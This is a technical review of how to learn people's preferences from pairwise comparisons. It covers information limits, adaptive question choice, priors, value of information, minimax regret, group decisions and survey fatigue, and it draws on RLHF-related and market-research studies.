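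Canal and colleagues also use the one-bit limit to derive a lower bound on the error in estimating a point. In d dimensions, the lowest error any method can achieve halves only once every d answers, because each halving requires one bit per dimension. In four dimensions, halving the error therefore takes at least four answers.

They tested the rules with simulated respondents on a map of 10,000 foods, built from 958,479 human judgements about which foods are similar. Over 80 questions in four dimensions, both rules did about as well as information gain at estimating the ideal and at ordering 15 randomly chosen foods. The rules clearly outperformed random questions and two earlier adaptive methods, one of them Jamieson and Nowak's.

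### Tournaments and invented options

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, choose pairs by borrowing the Swiss system from chess, in which players meet opponents with similar scores in each round. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, selects pairs that maximise p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins.

Despite its name, this rule measures only how uncertain the predicted answer is. It is half the volume-removal formula and has the same weakness. It gives the highest possible value to two items that are already known to be equally good, just as it does to two items with no data.

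In simulations with 100 items, where answers could include errors and ties, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that the method's scores still matched the true scores well. They matched more closely than scores from comparing all 4,950 pairs, which had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true scores. It is unclear how many comparisons the method saved, because the paper gives a budget of about 550 in one place and an average of just under 2,500 in another. The saving would be 89% in the first case and about half in the second.

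A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain, more than seven times the higher figure of 2,500. However, random pairs need only one round, while 2,500 Swiss InfoGain comparisons take 50 rounds if every item appears once per round.

A computer can also construct a pair instead of choosing one from a list. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) do this in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, using a different model of errors. They argue that people answer unreliably when options are nearly identical and when they are too different to have a common basis for comparison. If the level of noise is constant, as in the table of speeds, the most extreme pair looks best, even though it includes a robot arm moving at 0 m/s, which would never reach the plate.

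Their method places the two options on opposite sides of the current estimate, along the direction of greatest uncertainty. A one-dimensional search sets how far each option is from the estimate, which is roughly the size of the remaining uncertainty. If the agent estimates the person's ideal flat size at 50 m², with a standard deviation of 10 m², it asks about flats of roughly 40 and 60 m². Once the standard deviation falls to 2 m², it asks about 48 and 52 m².

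In this model, the difficulty of a comparison depends on the two options' relative distances from her ideal, so the closer pair can be as easy as the wider one. Under the Bradley–Terry model with fixed utilities, the closer pair would be harder. The two models therefore make different predictions about whether people can keep making finer distinctions, which determines how long halving remains useful.

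Nadagouda and colleagues found that constructed pairs beat random ones in simulations. When they tuned the controller of a simulated robot, their method gave the best results in every experiment, although searching a list of candidates sometimes came close. Ge and colleagues mention the common objection that people may not be able to make sense of constructed options. A flat of any size and rent is easy to imagine, but a point in an abstract space of texts may not correspond to anything a person could read.

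When the options must come from a fixed set, Nadagouda and colleagues construct the ideal pair and then look for real pairs close to it. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using the judgements of one randomly chosen person. The method predicted that person's preferences about as accurately as a full search by information gain and took much less time to select each question. Because they tested it on only one person, the result is weak evidence of how the method would work for people in general.

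### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods rely on a model of how people answer, and choosing comparisons this way can do harm if the model is wrong. Suppose the person's limit for a quiet flat is £400, but she refuses £256 by mistake. An agent that assumes error-free answers then searches only below £256. She accepts every price it offers, and it concludes that her limit is just under £256. In the two-round version, the mistaken refusal would stand out between acceptances at £240 and £272. The redundant questions that make a fixed list long also help the agent notice errors. An adaptive agent that allows for errors could also recover, because her repeated acceptances would make it doubt the first answer.

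Some experiments suggest that choosing pairs carefully helps little when the rest of the method is poor. In Canal and colleagues' simulations, random questions outperformed both earlier adaptive methods, neither of which modelled errors when choosing pairs. The researchers attribute this to the better estimation method they used with the random questions. In Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulations with few comparisons, a method that used random pairs for half its comparisons and Swiss pairing for the other half did worse than a Bradley–Terry model fitted only to random pairs.

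Canal and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong, by generating errors from a bell curve while the methods assumed a logistic one. Every method became less accurate, but their own rules still did best. This is a mild test, because the two curves are nearly the same except for very strong preferences. A person who overlooks the noise column, or cares about noise only in small flats, would depart much further from what the methods assume.

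Pukdee and colleagues proved that the fitted scores for such a person depend on which pairs appear in the data. An agent that asks mostly about the pairs it considers informative may therefore produce a different ranking from one that asks about pairs at random.

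## Using prior knowledge and stopping at a good decision

Better questions bring each answer closer to the one-bit limit, but they do not change how many bits the questioner needs. That number is smaller if the questioner already knows something about the person, which weakens premise 2, or if a good decision depends on only part of her preferences, which weakens premise 3.

### Types of renter

Suppose every renter belongs to one of 16 equally likely types, and everyone of the same type ranks the ten flats in the same order. The agent needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits to identify a renter's type, which determines the renter's whole ranking. Without the types, the ranking would take 21.8 bits. The other 17.8 bits have to come from elsewhere, such as earlier clients' answers or the agent's own assumptions.

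A prior is the set of probabilities that a questioner assigns to a person's possible preferences before asking anything. In the previous section, the agent considered four types of renter, who cared only about rent, commute, size or noise, and thought them equally likely. Suppose experience now suggests that half of renters care about rent, a quarter about commute, and an eighth each about size and noise. The entropy falls from 2 bits to:

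½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

The agent can match this average by asking about D and E first. Only someone who cares about rent picks E, so half of all clients finish after one question. For the rest, the agent asks about H and I, which identifies those who care about commute, and then about A and G, which separates size from noise. The question about D and E gives a full bit with the new prior, up from 0.81 bits when the four types were equally likely.

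Although this lowers the average, the less common clients, who care about size or noise, now answer three questions instead of two. If the agent has the frequencies backwards, and half of its clients care about noise, a quarter about size and an eighth each about commute and rent, the average rises to 2.6 questions, which is worse than assuming nothing and asking everyone two.

Errors make unusual people even harder to recognise. Suppose the agent thinks that 999 renters in 1,000 are of one type, that the other renter would give the opposite answer to every question, and that 10% of answers are wrong. Each unusual answer multiplies the odds in favour of the rare type by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. After three unusual answers, the agent still thinks it 58% likely that the client is of the common type and has answered wrongly three times. It takes a fourth unusual answer for the agent to think the rare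 type more likely. If the two types had been equally common, one answer would have made the agent 90% sure of the client's type.

The agent misreads anyone who fits none of the types. For example, a renter might be unable to pay more than £1,000 a month but otherwise want quiet. Asked to choose between D and E, she picks E because D costs £1,300. The agent concludes that she cares only about rent, stops asking questions, and recommends E, the cheapest flat on the list. It never finds out that she would much rather have A, which is quiet and costs £70 more.

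If the agent gave her actual preferences a probability of zero, more questions would not help, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero. A cautious agent could set aside 10% of the probability for people who fit no type. This would add only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, to the information needed to identify everyone else, though the agent would also have to ask a few extra questions to notice that someone did not fit.

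### Where priors come from

The agent learned its types from experience with earlier clients, which a new system doesn't have. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 in place of that experience. Its system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person wants to read. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to readers, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. OPEN then allows a wider range of possible weights for the features at the top of the list, on the assumption that readers differ more about them. The ranges are centred on zero, so OPEN doesn't assume in advance that readers like or dislike any feature.

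Each question compares two articles, each described by two of the ten features. OPEN chooses the pair with the highest information gain from the 990 possible pairs. GPT-4 then puts the question into ordinary language and adds an example of each kind of article.

Handa and colleagues tested six combinations of ways to ask questions and ways to predict choices, with 39 to 48 people in each. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The score rewarded methods that became accurate early. OPEN scored higher than GPT-4, both when GPT-4 wrote its own comparisons and when it predicted choices from the answers to OPEN's questions. OPEN's predictions were much worse when participants had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves.

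The study does not show how many questions the prior saved, because no two versions differed only in their priors. Participants also ranked the ten features by importance themselves, and those rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned from their comparisons. This suggests that a ranking of features leaves much to learn about a person's preferences. The list of features is also fixed, so if a reader chooses articles for a reason that GPT-4 left out, asking about the ten listed features cannot reveal it.

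A robot can build a prior by watching the person it works for. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright but ignore how close it comes to a bystander. If the robot assumes that the whole demonstration reflects the person's preferences, it starts with a false belief about how much she cares about that distance and has to use its first questions to correct it. Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot sort the features into three groups before it asks anything. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated consistently. For features she neglected, it discards the demonstration and treats every weight as equally plausible. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table, it assumes a weight near zero.

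In simulations with a robot arm, behaviour learned with this prior scored 13.0% higher after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten, than behaviour learned with the standard method, which trusts the whole demonstration. These are averages over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, and the largest gap in any of them was 30.8%, after four questions. Setting the irrelevant weights near zero without discarding anything else helped less. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from removing false information, which was worse than having no information.

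The sorting can go wrong. When the robot misclassified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded useful information and was at a disadvantage until the answers made up for the loss.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions. The new prior helped the robot learn (p < 0.001), and so did telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001). Combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also lowered the workload participants reported, but the prior did not affect it. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features in every condition, so sorting mistakes could not affect the result. They also told participants what the robot should aim for, so the study measured how well people could convey a given goal rather than their own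 preferences.

In the simulations, the explanations sometimes backfired. When the person had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then fell. The simulated person judged each pair by the neglected feature alone, so the answers did not show how much it mattered relative to the others.

### Letting a model answer first

For large datasets, a developer can start with a guess at every answer. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pick the better text in each pair, then tried to find its mistakes. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's choices and compared the model's scores with each choice. Where the scores strongly contradicted a choice, the system reversed it automatically. It sent the next most doubtful pairs to people, then trained a new reward model on their answers and the choices that looked most reliable. Each round used human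 answers for about 1% of the full dataset.

| Dataset | Pairs | Share labelled by people | Accuracy with GPT-4o alone | Accuracy with human answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (chatbot replies) | 161,000 | 6% | 74.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 93,000 | 7% | 78.8% | 88.0% |

Accuracy here means how often the reward model matches human choices on pairs it was not trained on. On HH-RLHF, a human answer on one of these selected pairs raised accuracy, on average, 15.9 times as much as an answer on a random pair.

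The improvement depended on the human answers. In a test that began with the choices of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, five rounds of retraining without human answers raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when they were included. This fits the earlier point that computation cannot add information about people that is missing from the data.

However, Xu and colleagues took the human answers for this experiment from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and they altered the answers first. They trained a reward model on all the original human choices and reversed the choices it disagreed with, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and language models trained on the altered choices did perform better according to an AI judge. But the alteration required the full set of human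 answers, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. It also made the answers more like the output of a reward model, and so probably easier for another reward model to predict. Real annotators might have to label more than 6 or 7% of the pairs to reach the same accuracy.

The method can also miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer reply, the reward model learns the same preference. Its scores then agree with GPT-4o's choices, so those pairs are not sent to a person. As a safeguard, the user checks a sample of the choices that look most reliable, but it is less than 0.1% of the data.

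### Finding the best flat

Finding the best of ten flats takes nine comparisons, while ranking them all takes 22. The agent can use the earlier routine for finding a voter's least favourite option, but keep the winner of each comparison instead of the loser. It could also run a knockout tournament, which also takes nine comparisons but groups them into four rounds of five, two, one and one.

If the agent can't infer anything from the flats' features, it needs at least nine comparisons to find the favourite among ten flats. A flat that has never lost a comparison could still be the favourite, so the other nine must each lose at least once, and each comparison has only one loser.

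Finding her favourite of ten flats takes nine answers, although naming it takes only 3.3 bits, because most of the information in those answers is about the rest of the ranking. When all rankings are equally likely, asking about D and G gives one bit about the ranking but only 0.2 bits about which flat is the favourite. Eight times in ten, her favourite is neither D nor G, and the answer does not help to find it. If the agent keeps comparing the current winner with the next flat, the information about the favourite rises from 0.2 bits for the first answer to 0.47 for the ninth, and the nine amounts add up to 3.3 bits.

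Structure in her preferences reduces the number again, to at most four if they are single-peaked along a known line.

### The value of a question

The agent can often stop before it has found the favourite, because the comparisons that take the most answers to settle often matter least. Settling a 60/40 preference by majority takes about 65 answers, but the two flats differ in utility by only 0.41. If the agent skipped the questions and recommended one of the two at random, she would lose 0.2 in utility on average.

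Decision theorists judge a question by how much it is expected to improve the choice. This is its value of information:

value of a question = expected utility of the best choice after the answer − expected utility of the best choice now

Suppose the agent has narrowed the list to four flats and believes the following about the person's utilities:

| Flat | Utility |
|---|---|
| I | 10 |
| H | 6 or 2, equally likely |
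| B | 2 if H is 6, and 6 if H is 2 |
| J | 12 with a probability of 10%, otherwise 4 |

If she answers without error, asking her to compare H and B gives one bit of information, the most any comparison can give. But the agent will recommend option I whatever she says, so the question has zero value.

Asking about I and J gives only 0.47 bits of information, because the agent is 90% sure she will choose I. But if she chooses J, the agent changes its recommendation and her utility rises by 2. The expected utility of the best choice therefore rises from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2, so the question is worth asking if the effort of answering lowers her utility by less than 0.2. An agent using the rule from Bıyık and colleagues, which stops only when information gain no longer outweighs the effort of answering, would ask about H and B first.

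A question with no value alone can still be worth asking as part of a series. In the earlier example with flats I and F, the agent still thought it 68% likely that the person preferred I after she chose F, so one answer could not change its recommendation. If she chose F twice, and her errors were independent, that probability would fall to 19% and the agent would switch. Suppose the better flat is worth 1 more than the other. Being able to switch after two answers is then worth about 0.03, although the first answer alone is worth nothing. An agent that looks only one question ahead will stop too early in cases like this.

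### Regret

Calculating the value of information requires probabilities, which the agent may not have, but minimax regret doesn't require them. An option's regret is how much less utility it gives the person than the best option would. Its maximum regret is the largest regret it could have under any preferences consistent with the person's answers so far. The agent recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

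Suppose the agent knows only that the person cares mostly about noise or mostly about commute:

| Flat | Utility if noise matters most | Utility if commute matters most | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| J | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 2 |

Flat D is not the person's favourite under either possibility, but choosing it would leave her at most 2 worse off than choosing the best flat. If she considers that close enough, the agent can recommend D without asking anything. One more question, about I and J, would reveal her favourite and reduce the regret to zero. If the two possibilities were equally likely, this question would be worth 10 − 8.5 = 1.5.

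The rule's weakness is that it gives improbable cases the same importance as likely ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she can't afford more than £1,000 a month, in which case I has a utility of 10 and D and J have 0. The maximum regret of D rises to 10, so the agent recommends I instead. If the other two cases are equally likely, D still has the higher expected utility, at 8.4 against 7.0. Like a prior, the rule also offers no protection against preferences that the agent left off its list.

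*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that uses maximum regret to pick a text or image for one user. An AI model first generates 20 texts or 40 images in response to a request. UserAlign describes each one by a list of numbers from an existing AI model and assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of those numbers. The user repeatedly compares the option that looks best so far with the one that could beat it by the most under any weights still considered possible. That largest possible advantage is the leading option's maximum regret, and UserAlign can stop once it falls below a chosen limit.

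UserAlign has no prior based on other users. It needs fewer questions because it treats every answer as correct and rules out all the weights that contradict it. The researchers argue that this assumption is realistic because people have clear and stable preferences during a short session. If a user answers wrongly, UserAlign rules out her true weights, and it falls back on the best-fitting weights only if no weights agree with all of her answers. The researchers also describe a version that allows for errors, with a guarantee that it will probably find a nearly best option, but in their simulations it ruled out possible weights much more slowly.

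The researchers tested UserAlign with 960 people recruited online. Half of them judged suggestions about food and half judged images. Some played the part of a described character, and others followed their own taste. At the end, participants compared the chosen item with the model's default response. The table shows how often they preferred the chosen item:

| Task | Comparisons | Item picked at random | Fitted to random pairs | UserAlign |
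|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, playing a character | 10 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Food, own taste | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, playing a character | 20 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

After half as many comparisons, UserAlign scored between 79% and 83%. It did better than random pairs on every measure, but for images judged by people's own taste the difference was well within the margin of error. Most of the improvement over a random item came from simply asking ten or twenty questions, and less came from choosing them well.

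Finding the best of 20 items without any structure would take 19 comparisons, and finding the best of 40 would take 39. UserAlign used about half as many. In their study with people, Pădurean and colleagues found that participants usually liked the result better than the default, but did not check whether it was their favourite. They also fixed the number of questions in advance, so only their simulations tested the stopping rule.

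### A few questions per voter

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that when a decision concerns a whole population, one comparison per voter can be enough to find the option with the highest average utility. As in the section on learning weights, each voter's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. The questioner asks each voter about a different random direction of change, such as "larger but noisier", and voters tend to accept directions that resemble their own weights. Adding up all the accepted directions and dividing by the number of voters gives the average of everyone's weights, apart from a known scaling factor. Because utilities are weighted sums, the average weights determine every option's average utility.

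The number of voters needed is proportional to the number of features and to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error in the average weights. It does not depend on the size of the population.

This seems to contradict Whitfill and Slocum's earlier result that the order of people's preferences cannot reliably show which option is best on average, but the two results rest on different assumptions. The paper scales every voter's weights to the same overall length, so no voter can care more about the outcome than another. If the outcome mattered ten times as much to some voters as to the rest, the method would still count them all equally. The paper also lets the questioner construct a pair of options for any direction.

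One comparison per voter cannot reveal how divided the voters are. Imagine two towns and two questions, with rent and commute left aside:

- Would you choose A, which is quiet and smaller, or H, which is loud and larger?
- Would you choose I, which is quiet and larger, or B, which is loud and smaller?

In one town, half the people want a quiet street and half want a lively one, and nobody cares about the size of their flat. In another, half want a large flat and half want a small one that is easy to clean, and nobody cares about noise. Both towns split evenly when asked about noise and when asked about size, so a council that asked each person only one of these questions could not tell the towns apart, even if it asked everyone. But building only quiet flats would please half of the first town and annoy the other half, while nobody in the second town would mind.

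Asking each person both questions solves the problem, because everyone who chooses A also chooses I in the first town but B in the second. The paper proves that, with enough voters, two comparisons per voter are enough to work out the whole distribution of weights. The questioner can then favour options with high average utility that don't leave some voters much worse off than others. Asking each voter once whether they *strongly* prefer an option also works, for almost any definition of "strongly", but the paper does not calculate how many voters this would take.

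If each voter answers only two questions, learning finer details of the distribution may take an enormous number of voters. One such detail is the third moment, which can show whether a few voters have extreme views in one direction. The paper's upper limit on the number of voters needed grows with d² for three questions per voter and (d + 1)¹¹ for two, where d is the number of features. For ten features, these factors are 100 and about 285 billion. The true requirement could be much lower, since these are upper limits for particular methods.

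The questioner also has to know which answers came from the same person. According to the paper, datasets for training AI systems usually do not record this. Without that record, two answers from one annotator provide no more information about divisions than single answers from two annotators.

### Finding an acceptable option

People making a decision together may care less about the average than about avoiding options that some of them strongly oppose. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* studies a criterion that gives each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block an option if more than 70% of the options are ones that every member prefers to it. An option that no group can block is in the proportional veto core, a concept the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

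Suppose nine friends want to rent one of the ten flats together. Each in turn removes their least favourite remaining flat, and they rent the last one left. The paper uses this procedure, which always produces a flat that no group can block. The first friend needs nine comparisons to find their least favourite, the second needs eight, and the last needs one. They make 45 comparisons in total, an average of five each. If each friend ranked all ten flats, the group would need 198 comparisons in total.

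The same procedure works for a large population choosing among an unlimited number of options, such as statements that a language model could write. The questioner takes a random sample of statements and has randomly chosen voters remove one each. Because of the sampling, the result satisfies the criterion only approximately. The paper's formula gives a sample of about 10,800 statements and as many voters if a group must prefer an extra 10% of the statements before it can block one, and the procedure should succeed 95% of the time. These numbers do not depend on the size of the population.

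Most of the effort goes into identifying which statement is acceptable. With the same 10% margin, a random sample of 30 statements has at least a 95% chance of containing one that no group can block. But the paper proves that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of statements and voters at least proportional to 1/ε² to identify one, where ε is the margin.

The paper also tested the approach on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. Sampling found statements that came close to meeting the criterion, while established voting rules such as plurality, in which the option with the most first choices wins, sometimes chose statements that fell well short.

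In this procedure each voter answers only one question, which is to name the worst statement on a list that starts with 10,800. If voters can only compare two statements at a time, the average voter has to make about 5,400 comparisons, which would take 15 hours at ten seconds each. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the total number of comparisons for a given sample has to grow in proportion to the number of voters multiplied by the number of statements.

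## What answering costs people in time, effort and error

Most of the earlier calculations counted questions without considering whether one person could answer them all. Market researchers and economists have studied this with choice experiments, which are surveys where respondents choose between two or more options described by their features. Many also let respondents choose "none of these".

### How long people can keep answering

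*How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?* (Johnson and Orme, 1996) reanalysed 21 commercial surveys about products from drinks to aeroplanes. Each respondent answered between 8 and 20 questions, for a total of about 100,000 answers. Because each respondent saw a different set of questions, Johnson and Orme could estimate average utilities from everyone's first answer alone, then from everyone's second answer, and so on.

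Reliability here is the squared correlation between utilities estimated separately for two random halves of the respondents. In eight of the larger surveys, it averaged 0.724 for the first five questions and 0.737 for the next five. In the three surveys with 20 questions, the last ten answers were at least as reliable as the first ten. People also sped up, from about 35 seconds on the first question to about 12 on the last, so 20 questions took about five minutes.

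Johnson and Orme found that doubling the number of questions per person reduced the error in the estimated utilities by about 30%, roughly as much as doubling the number of people would. They also noted that a few people answering very long questionnaires could not represent a varied population. Both worked for Sawtooth Software, whose product had generated all 21 surveys. They did not report how many people quit before finishing.

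Academic studies have reached similar conclusions. Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen (2011), in *Does the number of choice sets matter?*, gave 1,053 people 5, 9 or 17 questions about dental services. Response rates did not differ between the groups, and people with more questions were no less certain of their answers. The only sign of strain was that the answers of people with 17 questions varied somewhat more at random than those of people with 5. In *How much is too much?* (2007), a survey about power cuts in Sweden, the number of questions had no significant effect on how much households appeared willing to pay to avoid power cuts.

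In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) looked for fatigue in five transport surveys with 8 to 16 questions each. The questions came in random order, so later ones were no harder on average. For each position in the survey, they estimated a multiplier on the difference in utility in the Bradley–Terry formula. The multiplier measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities, so it falls if people tire and answer more randomly. It did not decline steadily in any of the surveys, and in several it tended to rise.

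Consistency did fall sharply once, by 65% between the first and second questions among Danish travellers who were not commuting. Hess and colleagues do not attribute this drop to fatigue. Many of these people chose the left-hand option in the first question, which made their answers easy to predict but revealed little about how they valued time and money. Highly consistent answers can therefore contain little information about a person's preferences.

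The best-known evidence of fatigue comes from a 1994 study by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly. Each person compared random pairs from a set of nine options until the questioner could infer a full ranking. People answered 13 questions on average, and at most 16, and their choices became less consistent as they went on. *Not bored yet*, which Daly later wrote with Hess and another researcher, suggests that seeing the same options repeatedly may have bored them.

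If people find repeated options more tiring than new ones, most surveys understate how tiring it is to rank a fixed list, because they use new options in each question. A letting agent who ranks ten flats by merge sort may show a client each flat about five times. Surveys may be a better guide to how tiring the questions are when the agent wants to learn how much the client values each feature, since the agent can then ask about new flats every time.

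People have managed longer series of comparisons between familiar options. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026), 3,510 American academics compared journals and other publication venues in pairs, averaging 46 comparisons each. Only 3.3% of their answers contradicted the rankings the researchers inferred from those answers, and 56% of respondents never contradicted themselves.

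A lack of contradictions is weaker evidence of accuracy here than it seems. Respondents compared only places they had listed themselves, typically about 15, and ranking 15 options takes at least 41 comparisons. With 46 answers, there is little redundancy, so a wrong answer may produce a wrong ranking instead of a contradiction. A sorting method with no redundant questions would produce no contradictions even if the person answered at random.

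Evidence about longer surveys is limited. Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024), a conference talk, describes three studies of 32 questions each that found some fatigue but few practical consequences. The company's guide *Selecting the Number of Tasks* warns that more than about 30 questions may produce poor data. Hess and colleagues also mention an experiment with 96 questions, where consistency rose at first and later fell.

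Thirty questions are enough for some of the tasks in earlier sections, but not for others. In *An exploration of the non-iterative time trade-off method to value health states*, the median time in one version of the survey was 87 seconds for the first choice, 21 for the second and 15 for the last. At 15 seconds per answer, the earlier counts become:

| Task | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best of ten flats | 9 | 2 minutes |
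| Rank ten flats, no errors | 22 | 6 minutes |
| Learn ten feature weights to within 1%, no errors | 63 | 16 minutes |
| Estimate one difference in utility from repeated choices | 127 | 32 minutes |
| Rank ten flats by repeating questions, 25% errors | 264 | 66 minutes |
| Rank 1,000 options, no errors | 8,530 | 36 hours |

The person looking for a flat could rank all ten within minutes. But if a quarter of her answers were wrong, she would need over an hour and would see the same pairs about twelve times each.

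### Easy questions and informative questions

Bıyık and colleagues' robots learned faster from questions that people found easy. Survey designers, however, often have to choose between easy questions and informative ones, because the questions that should reveal most in theory can be hard to answer. If two flats differ in rent, commute, size and noise, one answer gives information about how much all four matter to a person. But she has to weigh four differences at once, and she may simplify the problem by ignoring some of them.

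Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, tested ways to make comparisons simpler with 3,320 Dutch adults. Each respondent had 21 questions about which of two health states was better. Each state had five features, including mobility and pain, each at one of five levels of severity. In some versions of the survey, the two states had the same level on three of the five features. Some versions also used shades of purple to show severity or highlighted the features that differed.

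| Version | Gave up during the comparisons | Consistency, relative to the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.7% | 1.00 |
| Purple shading only | 9.8% | 1.01 |
| Three features the same | 9.6% | 1.33 |
| Three the same, differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.64 |
| Three the same, purple shading | 7.3% | 1.67 |

Shading alone kept more people in the survey but didn't make their choices more consistent. Making three features the same across the options improved both retention and consistency, and combining this with shading worked best.

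Options that share three features usually differ less in utility, so more consistent answers about them may not contain more information. Suppose all five features matter equally and differ independently, and two states in the plain version typically differ in utility by 1. If only two features differ, the typical difference falls to √(2/5), or 0.63. Multiplying this by the increase in consistency gives 0.84 without shading and 1.05 with it. An answer about which state is better then provides 0.12 bits without shading and 0.18 with it, compared with 0.16 in the plain version. In this rough calculation, sharing features reduces the information in each answer unless shading helps people see the remaining differences. Jonker and colleagues suspect that sharing fewer than three features would be a better compromise.

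The easier questions also changed which features appeared to matter. In the plain version, people gave extra weight to the features at the top and bottom of the list. When those features were the same for both options, people had to consider the others. A difficult layout can therefore bias the estimated weights and also add random errors, much as uneven attention did in Xing's examples.

Jonker and colleagues found no fatigue in any version. In the two versions without shared features, people were less consistent on the first three questions than on later ones. More than half of those who gave up during the comparisons did so within the first three questions, which suggests that they quit more because of difficulty than length. In an earlier survey with 28 questions, which used both shared features and shading, only 1% gave up. Jonker and colleagues suspect this was partly because the respondents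 belonged to a scientific panel and were paid several euros instead of less than one.

People who gave up were older and slightly less educated on average than those who finished. When they drop out, the results contain less information about people like them, even if everyone who remains answers carefully.

In another health survey, reported in *Japanese value set for the Functional Assessment of Cancer Therapy Eight Dimension*, 67% of respondents found it difficult or very difficult to choose between health states. When asked how they had decided, 44% said they concentrated on the features highlighted in yellow, and 18% said they considered just a few features. Of the 2,320 people who finished, 78 chose the same side every time, but removing them barely changed the results.

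In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents chose between two packages of services or neither. When the survey repeated a question, respondents made the same choice only 57.9% of the time. If there had been only two possible answers, the earlier formula for agreement would imply an error rate of 30% and 0.12 bits per balanced question. Respondents had to consider eight features of services that many may never have used, so some may have had no settled preference.

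Close decisions also take longer. *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions* found that people spent more time on pairs of health states with similar severity than on pairs where one was clearly milder. If the person's time is limited, the questioner should therefore compare questions by bits of information per minute. A question that yields 0.5 bits in 10 seconds provides 3 bits a minute, while one that yields 0.7 bits in 20 seconds provides only 2.1.

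When survey respondents can choose "none", they seem to do so mainly to reject poor options, not to avoid close decisions. Johnson and Orme had suspected that respondents were avoiding close decisions, in which case they would choose "none" more often when the second-best option was nearly as good as the best. In seven of the 15 surveys where they checked this, people chose "none" less often when the second-best option was more attractive. The results were unclear in the other eight.

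### Preferences that change during the survey

Even if people answer consistently, their later answers may reflect different preferences from their earlier ones. In seven of the larger surveys that Johnson and Orme analysed, brand was on average 1.93 times as important as price in the first question. By the tenth, the two were about equally important. Across 18 surveys, the importance of brand relative to price fell by about 20% between the first and second halves of the questions.

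Johnson and Orme suggest that people start by using brand as a shortcut and become better shoppers as they learn to notice finer differences. The change was about 25% among respondents who had not already completed another exercise about the same kind of choice, and about 5 to 10% among those who had.

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people may discover their true preferences through practice. Hess and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for changes they found in their transport surveys. In one survey, people became more sensitive to journey time, cost and safety as they answered more questions, but by different amounts.

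The same changes could also mean that the survey was creating preferences. If a questionnaire keeps showing the person different rents, she may start to treat rent as important because so many questions involve it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* similarly distinguishes preferences that people already have from preferences that they construct when asked. More consistent answers do not show which kind she has, because a person can apply a rule she has just invented as reliably as one she has followed for years.

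One way to test whether people discover settled preferences or construct them from the questions is to start them at different points. If they are discovering preferences, their answers should become more alike with practice, but if they are constructing them, the starting point should continue to matter. Hess and colleagues describe a study by Ian Bateman and others in which people repeatedly stated whether they would pay for unfamiliar goods that are not sold in markets. The prices they saw influenced their early answers, but this effect disappeared after several rounds. That supports discovery in this case, though it does not show that the values people settled on would guide their choices outside the survey.

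Whether to trust early or later answers also depends on the decision the questioner wants to predict. Johnson and Orme think early answers may be better for predicting impulse purchases, and later ones for expensive purchases that people think about at length. Someone choosing a flat will probably think about it for longer than she would about a survey question, so her later answers may be more useful.

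Adaptive questioning can produce a wrong estimate when a person's preferences change partway through. Suppose someone would initially pay up to £300 a month extra for a quiet flat, and an agent searches for her limit by repeatedly halving a range from £0 to £512. She accepts £256, refuses £384 and £320, and accepts £288. Thinking about these prices then makes her more careful with money, and her limit falls to £200. She refuses every later price, since all are above £288, and the agent concludes that her limit is just over £288. Each answer was truthful when she gave it, but the estimate is about £88 too high. Asking about £256 again at the end would have revealed the change, because she would now refuse it.

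### Why some surveys ask for only a yes or no

To put a value on environmental damage, economists often ask people whether they would pay a stated price to prevent it. This is a pairwise comparison between paying for the protection and going without it. A "yes" at $200 shows only that the person would pay at least $200, so asking for the most they would pay seems far more informative.

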